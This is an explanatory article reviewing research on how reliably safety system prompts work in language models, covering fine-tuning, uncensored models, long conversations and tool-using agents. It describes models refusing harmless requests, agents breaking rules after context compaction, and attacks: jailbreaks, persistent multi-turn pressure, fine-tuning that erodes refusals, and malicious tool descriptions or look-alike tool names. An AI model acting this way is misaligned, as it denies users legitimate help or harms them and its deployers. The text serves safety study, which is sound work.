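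An experiment by Geng and colleagues supports this. They labelled the competing instructions as constraints 1 and 2, and stated in the system message which should take priority. Obedience to the favoured instruction rose from 6.8% to 37.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 14.2% to 75.8% in Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model was much better at applying a priority stated in the prompt, even though it hardly gave the system message priority by default. Deployers can rarely use this method, because they don't know in advance which part of a user's message will conflict with their rules.

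None of these comparisons isolates size. Developers can train the members of a family on different data, or train the small ones to copy the large ones, and they rarely disclose how much training on conflicts each received. The two Qwen3 models in the table also differ in architecture. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* doesn't isolate size either, because it treated each model as a single factor that combines family, size and training. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same conflicts and test them on new ones. Geng and colleagues trained only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two, with inconsistent gains.

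Reasoning before the reply can matter as much as model size. Turning on reasoning raised Gemma 4 26B-A4B's score in McCauley and colleagues' conflicts from 84.4% to 91.2%, almost matching the 31B model's score without reasoning. Increasing reasoning effort from low to medium raised GPT-5 nano's score from 71.3% to 82.3%, but slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. A deployer who can't run a larger model can test this setting on their current model.

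## What does fine-tuning do to the hold of a system prompt?

Fine-tuning can weaken a safety prompt, leave its effect intact or make it counterproductive. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the last two outcomes with the same prompt after training Llama 2 7B Chat on school maths problems. When they trained without Llama 2's safety prompt, adding it afterwards cut the attack success rate from 11% to 1%. When they trained with the prompt, using it afterwards raised the rate from 7% to 18%. A deployer who downloads someone else's fine-tuned model rarely knows whether it was trained with a safety prompt.

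Fine-tuning also changes how often a model refuses when there is no system prompt. So a fine-tuned model that gives more harmful answers may have lost some of its refusals, may give the system prompt less weight, or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found in their own tests that even entirely harmless training examples can damage the refusals of instruct models.

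### A distilled model tells requests apart less well than its parent

According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was made by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with worked answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, discriminability (d'), which measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, averaged 2.29 for the parent and 0.98 for the fine-tune. If each model refused 5% of safe requests, the parent would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests and the fine-tune about 25%.

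Both models answered the same 850 requests under the same system prompts. Each d' is an average over eight prompt families and, where available, a run with no prompt, so one unlucky wording can't explain the gap. The gap is about six times the largest average difference between prompt families, so a deployer is unlikely to close it by rewording the system prompt.

The gap doesn't show that the fine-tune gives the system prompt less weight. Showing that would require knowing how much each model's refusals change when a deployer adds a safety prompt, and the published d' values average over that change. Most of the test also ran the fine-tune with system prompts, which DeepSeek advises against. The scoring may also affect the gap, because it counted safe help as a failure to refuse, and a model trained to reason at length might give more of such help.

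A second distilled model, built by DeepSeek on Qwen2.5-32B, had a d' of 1.18. Low scores are therefore not limited to models built on Llama, but the study didn't include Qwen2.5-32B itself for comparison.

### Public fine-tunes differ widely under the same safety prompt

Most public fine-tunes come from much smaller projects than DeepSeek's. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited a selection of them. They compared seven fine-tunes and the raw base model of Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B with their parent. They used 15 benchmarks to score each model from 0 to 100 on four axes:

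- safety, which covers direct harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of its refusals)
- cyber, which covers requests for help with attacks on computers
- acceptance of harmless requests
- general knowledge and reasoning

The table shows how many points the models lost relative to the instruct model. A negative number is a gain. We calculated the third row from the individual results.

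| Models | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average of all eight | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama, raw base model alone | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama, average of the seven fine-tunes | 3.1 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen, average of four fine-tunes | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |

Every model ran with the same safety prompt, which banned harmful and illegal content and told the model to refuse unsafe requests politely. The losses remained even with this prompt in place. Han and Takahashi did not test the models without it, so we can't tell from the figures how much worse they would have been.

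Han and Takahashi included the base model in their Llama average, although the instruct model was made from it and it is therefore not a fine-tune of the instruct model. Without it, the average loss on cyber almost disappears. One fine-tune, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 points on safety and 29.9 on cyber, nearly as much as the base model. The other six lost an average of 1.3 points on safety and gained an average of 4.3 on cyber.

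The base model's result also adds to what little evidence there is on safety prompts for recent base models. Even with an explicit instruction to refuse, the model scored 17.5 points lower on safety than its instruct version. The prompt may have helped, but it was far from a substitute for the instruct model's training.

Some fine-tunes became safer. Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2 points on safety and 11.6 on cyber while losing only 0.5 on acceptance of harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a model for calling functions in other software, gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on acceptance. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests of every kind, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. All four Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than their parent model did.

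The results for larger models were just as uneven. Four models derived from Llama-3.1-8B were on average 1.4 points safer than the instruct version but 8.4 points worse on cyber. Four derived from Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 points on safety and nothing on cyber.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Three language models labelled the responses, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. By the majority labels, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct resisted 56% of the harmful prompts but refused 73% of the harmless ones. The harmful prompts include jailbreaks and many of the harmless ones sound dangerous, which could explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that many labels are wrong. Han and Takahashi also picked models with good documentation, so the averages don't describe public fine-tunes in general.

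The audit also found no quick way to spot the damaged models. Safety notes on a model's download page were not a reliable sign. Comparing the refusal direction inside each fine-tune with the one in its parent didn't help much either. In Sushi-Coder, a Qwen fine-tune for programming, the direction had hardly moved, yet the model lost 13.5 points on safety.

### A one-sentence warning did little for badly damaged models

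Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, tested whether a prompt could remedy damage from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, in four formats. One was ordinary, and the other three kept the content harmless but presented it in ways a malicious user might choose to encourage blind obedience. Two of these three cast the model as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent".

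They then gave each model 520 harmful requests, with and without an extra sentence at the start of the system prompt: "You cannot be an Absolutely Obedient Agent." As an alternative remedy, they retrained the models with safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, making up half of the training data. A language model had rewritten these examples to match the style of the PIQA questions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

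| Format of the training data | No remedy | Warning in the system prompt | Style-matched safety examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Obedient agent | 8.27 | 7.73 | 0.19 |
| Restyled questions | 64.42 | 59.23 | 0.19 |
| Restyled questions and obedient agent | 79.81 | 72.13 | 0.19 |

The warning prevented about one in ten of the harmful answers, and the safety examples prevented nearly all of them. The style of the examples was crucial, since the last two models still gave harmful answers to 42.9% and 77.1% of the requests when Eiras and colleagues mixed in the same number of safety examples without rewriting them.

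The better remedy, training with style-matched safety examples, had limits. On a separate set of 100 harmful questions, the resulting models still had attack success rates of 5% to 11%, compared with 19% for the original chat model. They also tended to refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions than models trained with the other safety examples. In the worst-affected format, accuracy on PIQA fell from 72.7% to 58.5%. The main limit is that only someone who trains the model can use this remedy. A deployer who uses the finished weights without further training is left with options like the warning.

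### Safety prompts helped models with randomly altered weights

Safety prompts look much more effective in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's safety changes as its weights move away from their original values. They picked a random direction d, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and tested models with weights θ + αd, where θ is the original weights and α ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. In all four models they examined first, safety barely changed while α was near zero and then collapsed abruptly. They call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin.

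To summarise each basin in one number, they averaged 100 minus the attack success rate (in per cent) over the altered models, using three random directions and 80 harmful requests. A higher score is safer. Repeating this with different system prompts gave the following scores:

| Model | No system prompt | Model's default prompt | Llama 2's safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 80.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
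| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 81.1 | – | 90.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 20.8 | 74.1 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 56.1 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.6 | 77.4 | 81.6 |

Llama 2's safety prompt scored higher than an empty system prompt in every model. The gain was by far the largest in the first Mistral 7B Instruct, which had also responded strongly to safety prompts in other tests. Peng and colleagues conclude that the prompt improves safety in all the models, which is true compared with an empty prompt. However, the second Mistral version and the older Vicuna scored lower with it than with their own default prompts.

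These results are weaker evidence about fine-tunes than they appear. The changes to the weights were random, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction makes the training answers more likely. The score also leaves out altered models that answered every harmful request, which are the cases where a prompt has failed completely.

The method of counting refusals may also make the safety prompt look more effective than it is. Peng and colleagues searched each answer for typical refusal phrases. They noticed that the base version of Llama 2 sometimes repeated its system prompt instead of answering, and that the search counted this as a refusal. A chat model with damaged weights could do the same, and a safety prompt gives it more refusal phrases to repeat than an empty prompt does.

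The system prompt gave little protection when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B v1.5 on as few as ten such examples and kept each model's usual system prompt in place throughout. The attack success rate on 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama 2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. But training on 100 harmful examples together with 100 safe ones left both models almost as safe as before.

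### Training with the safety prompt can reverse its effect

Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment is the most useful one for deployers, because it uses real fine-tuning on harmless data and varies the prompt separately in training and in use. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To measure safety they wrote 400 direct harmful requests in four categories where fine-tuned models tend to do badly. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The results for fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs:

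| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Attack success rate | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.00% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% |

The maths problems used for training had nothing to do with safety. Adding the system prompt divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 11 in the model trained without it, but multiplied those odds by about 3 in the model trained with it.

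The conditioning account explains this well. Llama 2 Chat started with a strong link between its safety prompt and cautious answers. Fine-tuning it on thousands of maths problems, each with the safety prompt and a direct, helpful answer, teaches it a new link between the prompt and doing what the user asks. If the fine-tuner leaves the prompt out, the old link is more likely to survive. Wang and colleagues' "duck duck goose" experiment showed a similar process in pre-training.

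Two other safety prompts followed the same pattern. One places reminders to be responsible before and after the user's message, and the other shows the model an example of a refused request. When the same prompt was used during fine-tuning and afterward, attack success rates were 21.5% for the reminders and 27.6% for the example. Adding the prompts only after fine-tuning lowered the rates to 0.2% and 0.4%.

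Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used. In the maths experiment, this lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. They report that the method also reduced the loss of safety in Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and when models were fine-tuned on medical questions or general instructions.

If a fine-tuner used Llama 2's safety prompt throughout training, someone else deploying the model may make it safer by using a different one. For the model trained that way, switching to the reminders cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 6.9%, and switching to the example refusal cut it to 1.6%. It would help if fine-tuners published the system prompt they trained with, so that deployers could check whether they are using the same one. A deployer who copies it to match the training conditions may be choosing the least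 safe option.

The protection came from the safety text, not from the difference in format between training and use. When Lyu and colleagues took the model trained without a safety prompt and tested it with a different template that also had none, the attack success rate rose from 11.0% to 20.5%.

That protection was weaker against a deliberate attack. Lyu and colleagues also tested requests with an added string of characters that an algorithm had chosen to break refusals. Against the model trained without a safety prompt, these requests succeeded 36.7% of the time, and 15.0% once the prompt was added. Before the maths training, the rates were 4% without the prompt and 2% with it.

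### Why the warning failed where other prompts worked

Eiras and colleagues' warning was a much weaker prompt than Llama 2's. It forbade a particular role and mentioned neither harm nor refusal. For the model trained only on restyled questions, that role hadn't appeared in the training data. There is little reason to expect such a sentence to make a reader think of refusals, and probably even less reason to expect it to produce them in a model whose training data rarely paired the two.

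Their models were also more badly damaged. The same change in odds reduces the rate of harmful answers by a smaller proportion in a model that answers 80% of harmful requests than in one that answers 11%. But this explains only part of the difference, because the warning also changed the odds less. It divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.2 in one model and 1.5 in the other, while Llama 2's prompt divided them by 11 in Lyu and colleagues' model. Dividing the odds by 11 in the worst-affected model would have reduced the attack success rate from 79.8% to about 26%.

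The training data may also have changed how the models respond to instructions in general. The maths problems taught a skill, whereas Eiras and colleagues' formats trained models to obey the user. A model that has learned to follow any instruction in the latest message should be harder to restrain with a system prompt. Peng and colleagues trained their models on harmful examples with the system prompt in place, so the models learned to comply with the very requests the prompt was supposed to stop.

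The effect of having the prompt in training is the only one of these explanations that an experiment has isolated. The obvious next test is to give Eiras and colleagues' damaged models the full Llama 2 safety prompt. If the attack success rate dropped to a few per cent, the wording of the warning was the problem. If it stayed above 50%, the training had done damage that a prompt can't undo.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether ordinary fine-tuning is dangerous. Eiras and colleagues trained Llama 2 on seven data sets in their ordinary formats, including the same maths problems, and found no successful attacks among the 520 requests. They concluded that people who train a model for a specific task are unlikely to make it harmful by accident. Lyu and colleagues' maths model had an attack success rate of only 0.26% on those 520 requests but 11% on their own harder set, so the easier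 test alone would have missed most of the damage.

The amount of training probably matters too. Lyu and colleagues trained on the data six times at a higher learning rate, while Eiras and colleagues trained on it only once. Eiras and colleagues found no increase in harmful answers to their 100 additional harmful questions after ordinary training. They contrast this with earlier work on general instruction data, where one pass raised the attack success rate on the 520 requests to between 12% and 16%.

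Safety examples and safety prompts may compensate for each other's weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues found that with safety examples in the training data, almost no attacks succeeded when the harmful requests resembled those examples. They then wrote 100 harmful requests in the style of the maths problems. The original chat model refused nearly all of these, but the fine-tuned model answered many of them, even after training with safety examples. Adding a safety prompt at use, but not during fine-tuning, considerably reduced the number it answered. Eiras and colleagues solved a similar problem by restyling the safety examples, which works if the fine-tuner can predict the style of the harmful requests.

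### Fine-tuning can make small models less sensitive to wording

The experiments on safety count harmful answers, so they can't separate a loss of refusals from a loss of attention to instructions. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tests the effect of instructions more directly, though on a search task, judging whether a passage answers a query. Choi worded the instruction in ten ways and scored how well each model ranked passages under each wording, from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of a model's ten scores is its sensitivity to wording.

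Choi then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on the task, using one fixed instruction per training run, and repeated the measurement. None of the ten test instructions appeared in training.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
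| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Before training, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. After training with the short instruction, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The 8B model was already fairly insensitive to wording, and neither of its changes was clearly distinguishable from chance. But the difference between its two trained versions was clearly distinguishable from chance, so the instruction used in training can affect how a model responds to other instructions later. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker sign of the same difference, and Mistral-7B showed none.

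If fine-tuning also makes models depend less on the exact wording of safety prompts, those prompts could be easier to write. But a model may depend less on wording because it has learned what to do from the training examples and now relies less on the instruction, in which case a safety prompt would also have less influence. Choi's results don't show whether this happened, because all ten instructions asked for the same thing. Finding out would require fine-tuning a model and then giving it an instruction that conflicts with what it learned.

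The same gap exists for authority, because none of these studies ran a conflict test on a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes a model with a strong instruction hierarchy, such as Gemma 4 31B, has no published figure for how much of that hierarchy will survive.

### Nobody has properly tested a safety prompt on an uncensored model

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) catalogued 8,608 uncensored models on public download sites. Those tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average.

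A safety prompt may only multiply such a model's odds of refusal, which would achieve little if those odds are tiny. If the model refuses only 1% of harmful requests, a prompt that multiplied the odds by 12, like the invented one in the earlier Bayes' rule example, would raise refusals to about 11%. But an uncensored model that still follows instructions well could obey an instruction to refuse, at least until a user objects.

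The closest thing to a test is one model in Han and Takahashi's audit, a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They list it as "Abliterated", a common label for models with their refusals edited out. Under the shared safety prompt, it scored 1.9 points below its parent on safety and 0.7 points above it on cyber. The safety loss is surprisingly small for a model whose publisher set out to remove refusals, and it is smaller than the loss in several fine-tunes made for ordinary purposes.

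Other explanations are as plausible as the safety prompt, because no run left the prompt out. The edit may not have worked well in such a small model. The parent model already complied with about 44% of the harmful prompts by this measure, so it had less safety to lose. The judges also disagreed so often that a difference of two points means little.

A proper test would give the uncensored model and its parent the same harmful and harmless requests, with and without a safety prompt. The harmless requests are needed because a prompt strong enough to restore refusals might make the model refuse indiscriminately. The test should also include users who argue with the first refusal, since an uncensored model has no trained refusals to fall back on if a user persuades it to ignore the prompt. No published study appears to have measured this, so deployers have no evidence of this kind that a safety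 prompt will make an uncensored model safe.

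## Does a safety prompt hold in long conversations, under pressure and when the model uses tools?

A safety prompt is usually less reliable in these conditions than in a test with one short question. Most models follow their rules less well as the number of rules increases and the conversation gets longer. They also refuse less often when a user keeps pushing or when they can use tools. The size of the drop varies widely between models. Few studies of long conversations compare the same model with and without a safety prompt, so the best measurements of the prompt's own effect come from tests with tools.

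### Long lists of rules

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the Monkey Island stress test from a real system prompt for a text adventure game about pirates. They added between 1 and 20 guardrails, each an instruction to output certain text under a certain condition. They then sent messages to trigger each guardrail in turn, and a program checked the replies. A model passed only if it followed every guardrail in the conversation. None of the messages contradicted the system prompt or was meant to trick the model.

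The five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1) did reasonably well with a few guardrails, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of guardrails grew. Newer models have since replaced all five. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected had 5.1 guardrails on average.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the decline steeper. If a model followed each guardrail 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 59% of conversations with five guardrails and 12% with twenty. Each extra guardrail also needed its own trigger message, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more guardrails from the effect of a longer conversation.

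Eliav tested newer models in July 2026, with 10 to 160 rules for a single essay. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
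| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or more rules, no model produced a perfect essay. Eliav also fitted curves to estimate where compliance starts to drop sharply. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate was about 98 rules when they were in the system prompt and 104 when they were in the user's message. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it was 82 in the system prompt and 46 in the user's message. Perfect essays had almost disappeared by 80 rules, so most of these estimates presumably describe the share of individual rules that the model followed.

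That share matters more to a deployer who cares about one safety rule in a long list. If all rules were equally hard and failures were independent, Qwen 27B's results would mean it followed about 95% of its rules whether it had 10, 20 or 40. Claude Sonnet 5 would drop from 99% with 10 rules to 96% with 40. But the rules weren't equally hard. Every list included five basic ones, such as a required first word and a word limit, and with 80 rules the models almost never followed even those five at once. Adding rules can therefore make a model break ones it would otherwise follow.

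All these rules concern format and wording. A four-sentence safety prompt like Mistral's is far shorter than the lists that models had trouble following, but a deployer may keep adding product rules to the same system prompt. Adding rules during the conversation seems to be worse. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, accuracy dropped noticeably each time a constraint was added, and models did worse when constraints accumulated than when they got the same kind all at once.

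### The influence of a system prompt fades

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested system prompts in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The prompts told seven models, six of them open-weight, to play characters such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten different points and asked test questions at each one, including the safe and unsafe questions from XSTest. Even the longest conversations were well within the models' input limits.

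As conversations grew longer, the models' answers to a personality test moved away from the assigned persona and towards the answers they gave with no persona. The effect was stronger when the conversation was about ordinary tasks, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the persona. The personas at first made models more likely to answer unsafe questions, but as conversations continued, the refusal rate rose towards its level without a persona.

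So the fading made these models safer, because the system prompt had been making them refuse less often than they were trained to. A safety prompt is meant to make a model refuse more often. If it fades in the same way, a model with strong trained refusals should lose little, but the first Mistral 7B Instruct, which fully complied with most unsafe questions when it had no prompt, could drift back towards doing so. This is a prediction, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test safety prompts.

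How well a rule holds may also depend on whether it requires or prohibits something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether 12 models followed eight formatting rules in a simulated software debugging session. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

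Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5 397B and Nemotron Super 120B showed a similar gap between the two rules. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Gamage estimates that compliance falls below half after 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5, though with wide margins of error. The amount of text in the conversation predicted failures, but the number of turns had no clear independent effect.

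Safety prompts consist mostly of prohibitions, so this result is worrying, but there are two reasons to expect a safety prompt to last longer than Gamage's rules did. First, Gamage presents the rules as system-prompt instructions, but the models read them in a file at the second turn. Ye and colleagues found that text registers as less system-like the further it is from the start, so rules in a real system prompt may last longer. Second, the rule against bullet points has to suppress a habit, whereas most instruct models already tend to refuse harmful requests. A deployer's own bans, such as one on recommending drug doses, are closer to Gamage's rules because training may not support them.

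The conditioning account suggests why requirements would last longer than prohibitions. Each reply that includes the required incident number gives the model another example of compliance to copy, while each prohibited bullet list gives it an example of the violation.

In another test, Mu and colleagues filled the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 completed examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained further, more examples led to more failures when each example had its own turn, but not when all of them were in one user message. With separate turns, the example answers are marked as the assistant's own replies, so the conversation contains a record of an assistant ignoring its system prompt.

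### Persistent users wear refusals down

The users in those tests were not trying to break the rules. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user keeps pressing for harmful help after a refusal. Every model became substantially more likely to comply. In one run with a Llama model, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% at the eleventh step. Safety kept declining in longer conversations of up to 101 steps.

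Models differ greatly in how often they carry out a dangerous request after first refusing it. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, found that this happened after at most 10% of Llama-3.3-70B's refusals but after 60% of Mistral Large 3's. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of conversations but later complied in more than a quarter of those, so it kept refusing to the end in fewer than 43% of all its conversations.

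These two studies measure a model's whole defence, including its trained refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of a safety prompt. They do show that a test that stops at the first refusal can greatly overstate safety. Similarly, the prompted base models in the 2022 red-teaming experiment did well on fixed tests but not against live attackers.

### An agent's mistakes take effect immediately

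An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by searching the web, sending email or running commands. It usually works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next.

When a chatbot writes something harmful, a person still has to read it and act on it, and the deployer can filter the reply first. When an agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong person or deletes a company's database, the damage is immediate and may be impossible to undo. The user may also not notice, because the agent can cause harm and still finish the task they asked for.

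An agent also takes many actions per task. If each action independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, an agent that took 50 actions would have about a 40% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. So a failure rate that a deployer might tolerate in a chatbot can be far too high for an agent.

### Summaries can delete the rules

Long agent sessions contain more text than a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces older messages with a summary. This is called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how it affects rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. None of the seven models broke a rule while its full text was in view. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of trials on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, and 0% for GLM-5.1.

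The main cause was that the summary dropped the rule. A check on five of the models found that they never broke a rule the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. GLM-5.1 did well because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the company's rules 53% of the time. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar loss in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

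Two of Chen's findings are reassuring for safety prompts. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 points for rules that safety training already supports, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction also caused no increase when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, compared with a 50-point increase when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user.

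Compaction does not change a safety prompt if the software leaves the system message intact. But deployers of early Gemma and Mistral models had to put their rules in the first user message, which software might summarise with the rest of the conversation. They would need to check whether theirs does.

### Access to documents lowers refusals, and a safety prompt restores only part of them

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without the ability to look things up. It tested four small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B v0.3), uncensored versions of all four, and GPT-4o mini. One kind of agent searched Wikipedia, and two others, built with the Agno and AutoGen software frameworks, searched the open web.

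The safety prompt had two parts. Before a search, it told the model to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns, and to make the query more neutral or explain why it couldn't proceed. After the model wrote an answer, it told the model to check the answer for problems and revise it. We averaged the refusal rates of the four open-weight models on XSTest's unsafe questions and on harmful tasks from SafeArena, a benchmark for web agents:

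| Setting | XSTest, % refused | SafeArena, % refused |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 97 | 87 |
| No tools, uncensored version | 52 | 35 |
| Wikipedia agent | 79 | 62 |
| Wikipedia agent with safety prompt | 88 | 73 |
| Agno web agent | 75 | 62 |
| Agno web agent with safety prompt | 84 | 70 |
| AutoGen web agent | 83 | 59 |
| AutoGen web agent with safety prompt | 87 | 77 |

On average, the safety prompt restored between about 30% and 65% of the refusals that the models had lost, but the effect varied widely. In the Agno web agent, the prompt raised Qwen's refusals on XSTest from 55% to 77%, while Mistral's stayed at about 79%.

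Yu and colleagues emphasise that agents built on ordinary models often behave less safely than uncensored models without tools. On their tests of social bias, some agents refused much less often than the uncensored versions. On the two tests of harmful requests, every agent in the main comparison refused more often than the uncensored version of the same model, although a few came within three or four points. But in a further test, an agent built on Llama 3.2 3B that searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of keywords refused 68% of XSTest's unsafe questions and 36% of SafeArena's harmful tasks, compared with 78% and 54% for the uncensored version. The uncensored versions also varied widely, with Llama's refusing 79% of XSTest's unsafe questions and Qwen's only 6%. Yu and colleagues didn't give any uncensored model the safety prompt.

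The amount and quality of the retrieved text made little difference. For Llama 3.2 3B, a single document caused most of the drop in refusals, and a more accurate search didn't restore them. Instructions to search, fetch and summarise may make the request look like a routine research task. In the conditioning account, such text is usually followed by an answer rather than a refusal. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the agents differed from the plain models in both their instructions and the documents they read.

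Access to tools lowered refusal rates less in larger models, but it still lowered them. Gemma 3 27B refused 91% of SafeArena's harmful tasks without tools and 70% with access to Wikipedia. The 1-billion-parameter version's refusal rate fell from 82% to 24%.

This study's safety prompt was mild, since it let the model reword a harmful query and continue. A direct instruction to refuse might have recovered more. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure how many harmless requests the prompt made the agents refuse.

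### A general safety prompt did little against attacks through tools

In the previous study, the user asked for something harmful. An agent can also have an innocent user and a malicious tool. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Each of its 245 tasks, in areas such as financial analysis and web search, includes one attack. About three-quarters of the attacks come through the tools, for example in a misleading description of what a tool does. The rest come from the user or from the software that coordinates the agent.

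Zong and colleagues tested 13 models with and without a detailed safety prompt. The prompt instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and to stop if it noticed suspicious tool calls, attempts to reach passwords or actions that conflicted with what the user wanted. The attack success rate was 39.88% without the prompt and 38.65% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Seven of the nine proprietary models became safer with the prompt, but all four open-weight models (GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1) became slightly less safe. Kimi-K2 got worse by 5.3 percentage points.

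The small average combines larger effects in both directions. The prompt lowered the success rate by about 21 points for attempts to run malicious code and for attempts to steal credentials. It raised the rate by 9 points for attacks in which a malicious tool has nearly the same name as a trusted one, and by 7 points for attacks in which a tool's description is written to make the model prefer that tool.

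A likely reason is that stealing a password looks harmful, so a model that is readier to refuse will stop more often. Choosing between two similar tools doesn't look harmful, and a general warning gives the model no information about which one to trust. The prompt may even have made things worse by encouraging the model to pick tools labelled safe or reliable in their own descriptions, though Zong and colleagues didn't test this.

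They also put the safety prompt at the start of the user's request instead of in the system message, where it would usually go. For models that give the system message extra weight, the results may understate how much the same prompt could help there.

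## Should a deployer count a prompt as a safety measure, and what can be added to it?

A deployer can count a safety prompt as protection against users who ask for something harmful but give up when the model refuses, if tests on the deployer's own model show that it works. It shouldn't count as protection against people who keep trying, or be the only safeguard where a single failure would be serious. Further training, filters, limits on tools and changes to how the model generates text can each cover some of what the prompt misses.

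### Whether a prompt is enough depends on the deployment

A deployer can write a safety prompt in minutes, without training data or hardware, and it adds only a few tokens to each request. If the model then refuses too much or too little, the deployer can change the wording the same day. The prompt can also have a large effect, as it did for the first Mistral 7B Instruct. Most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful probably won't spend hours trying to get round a refusal.

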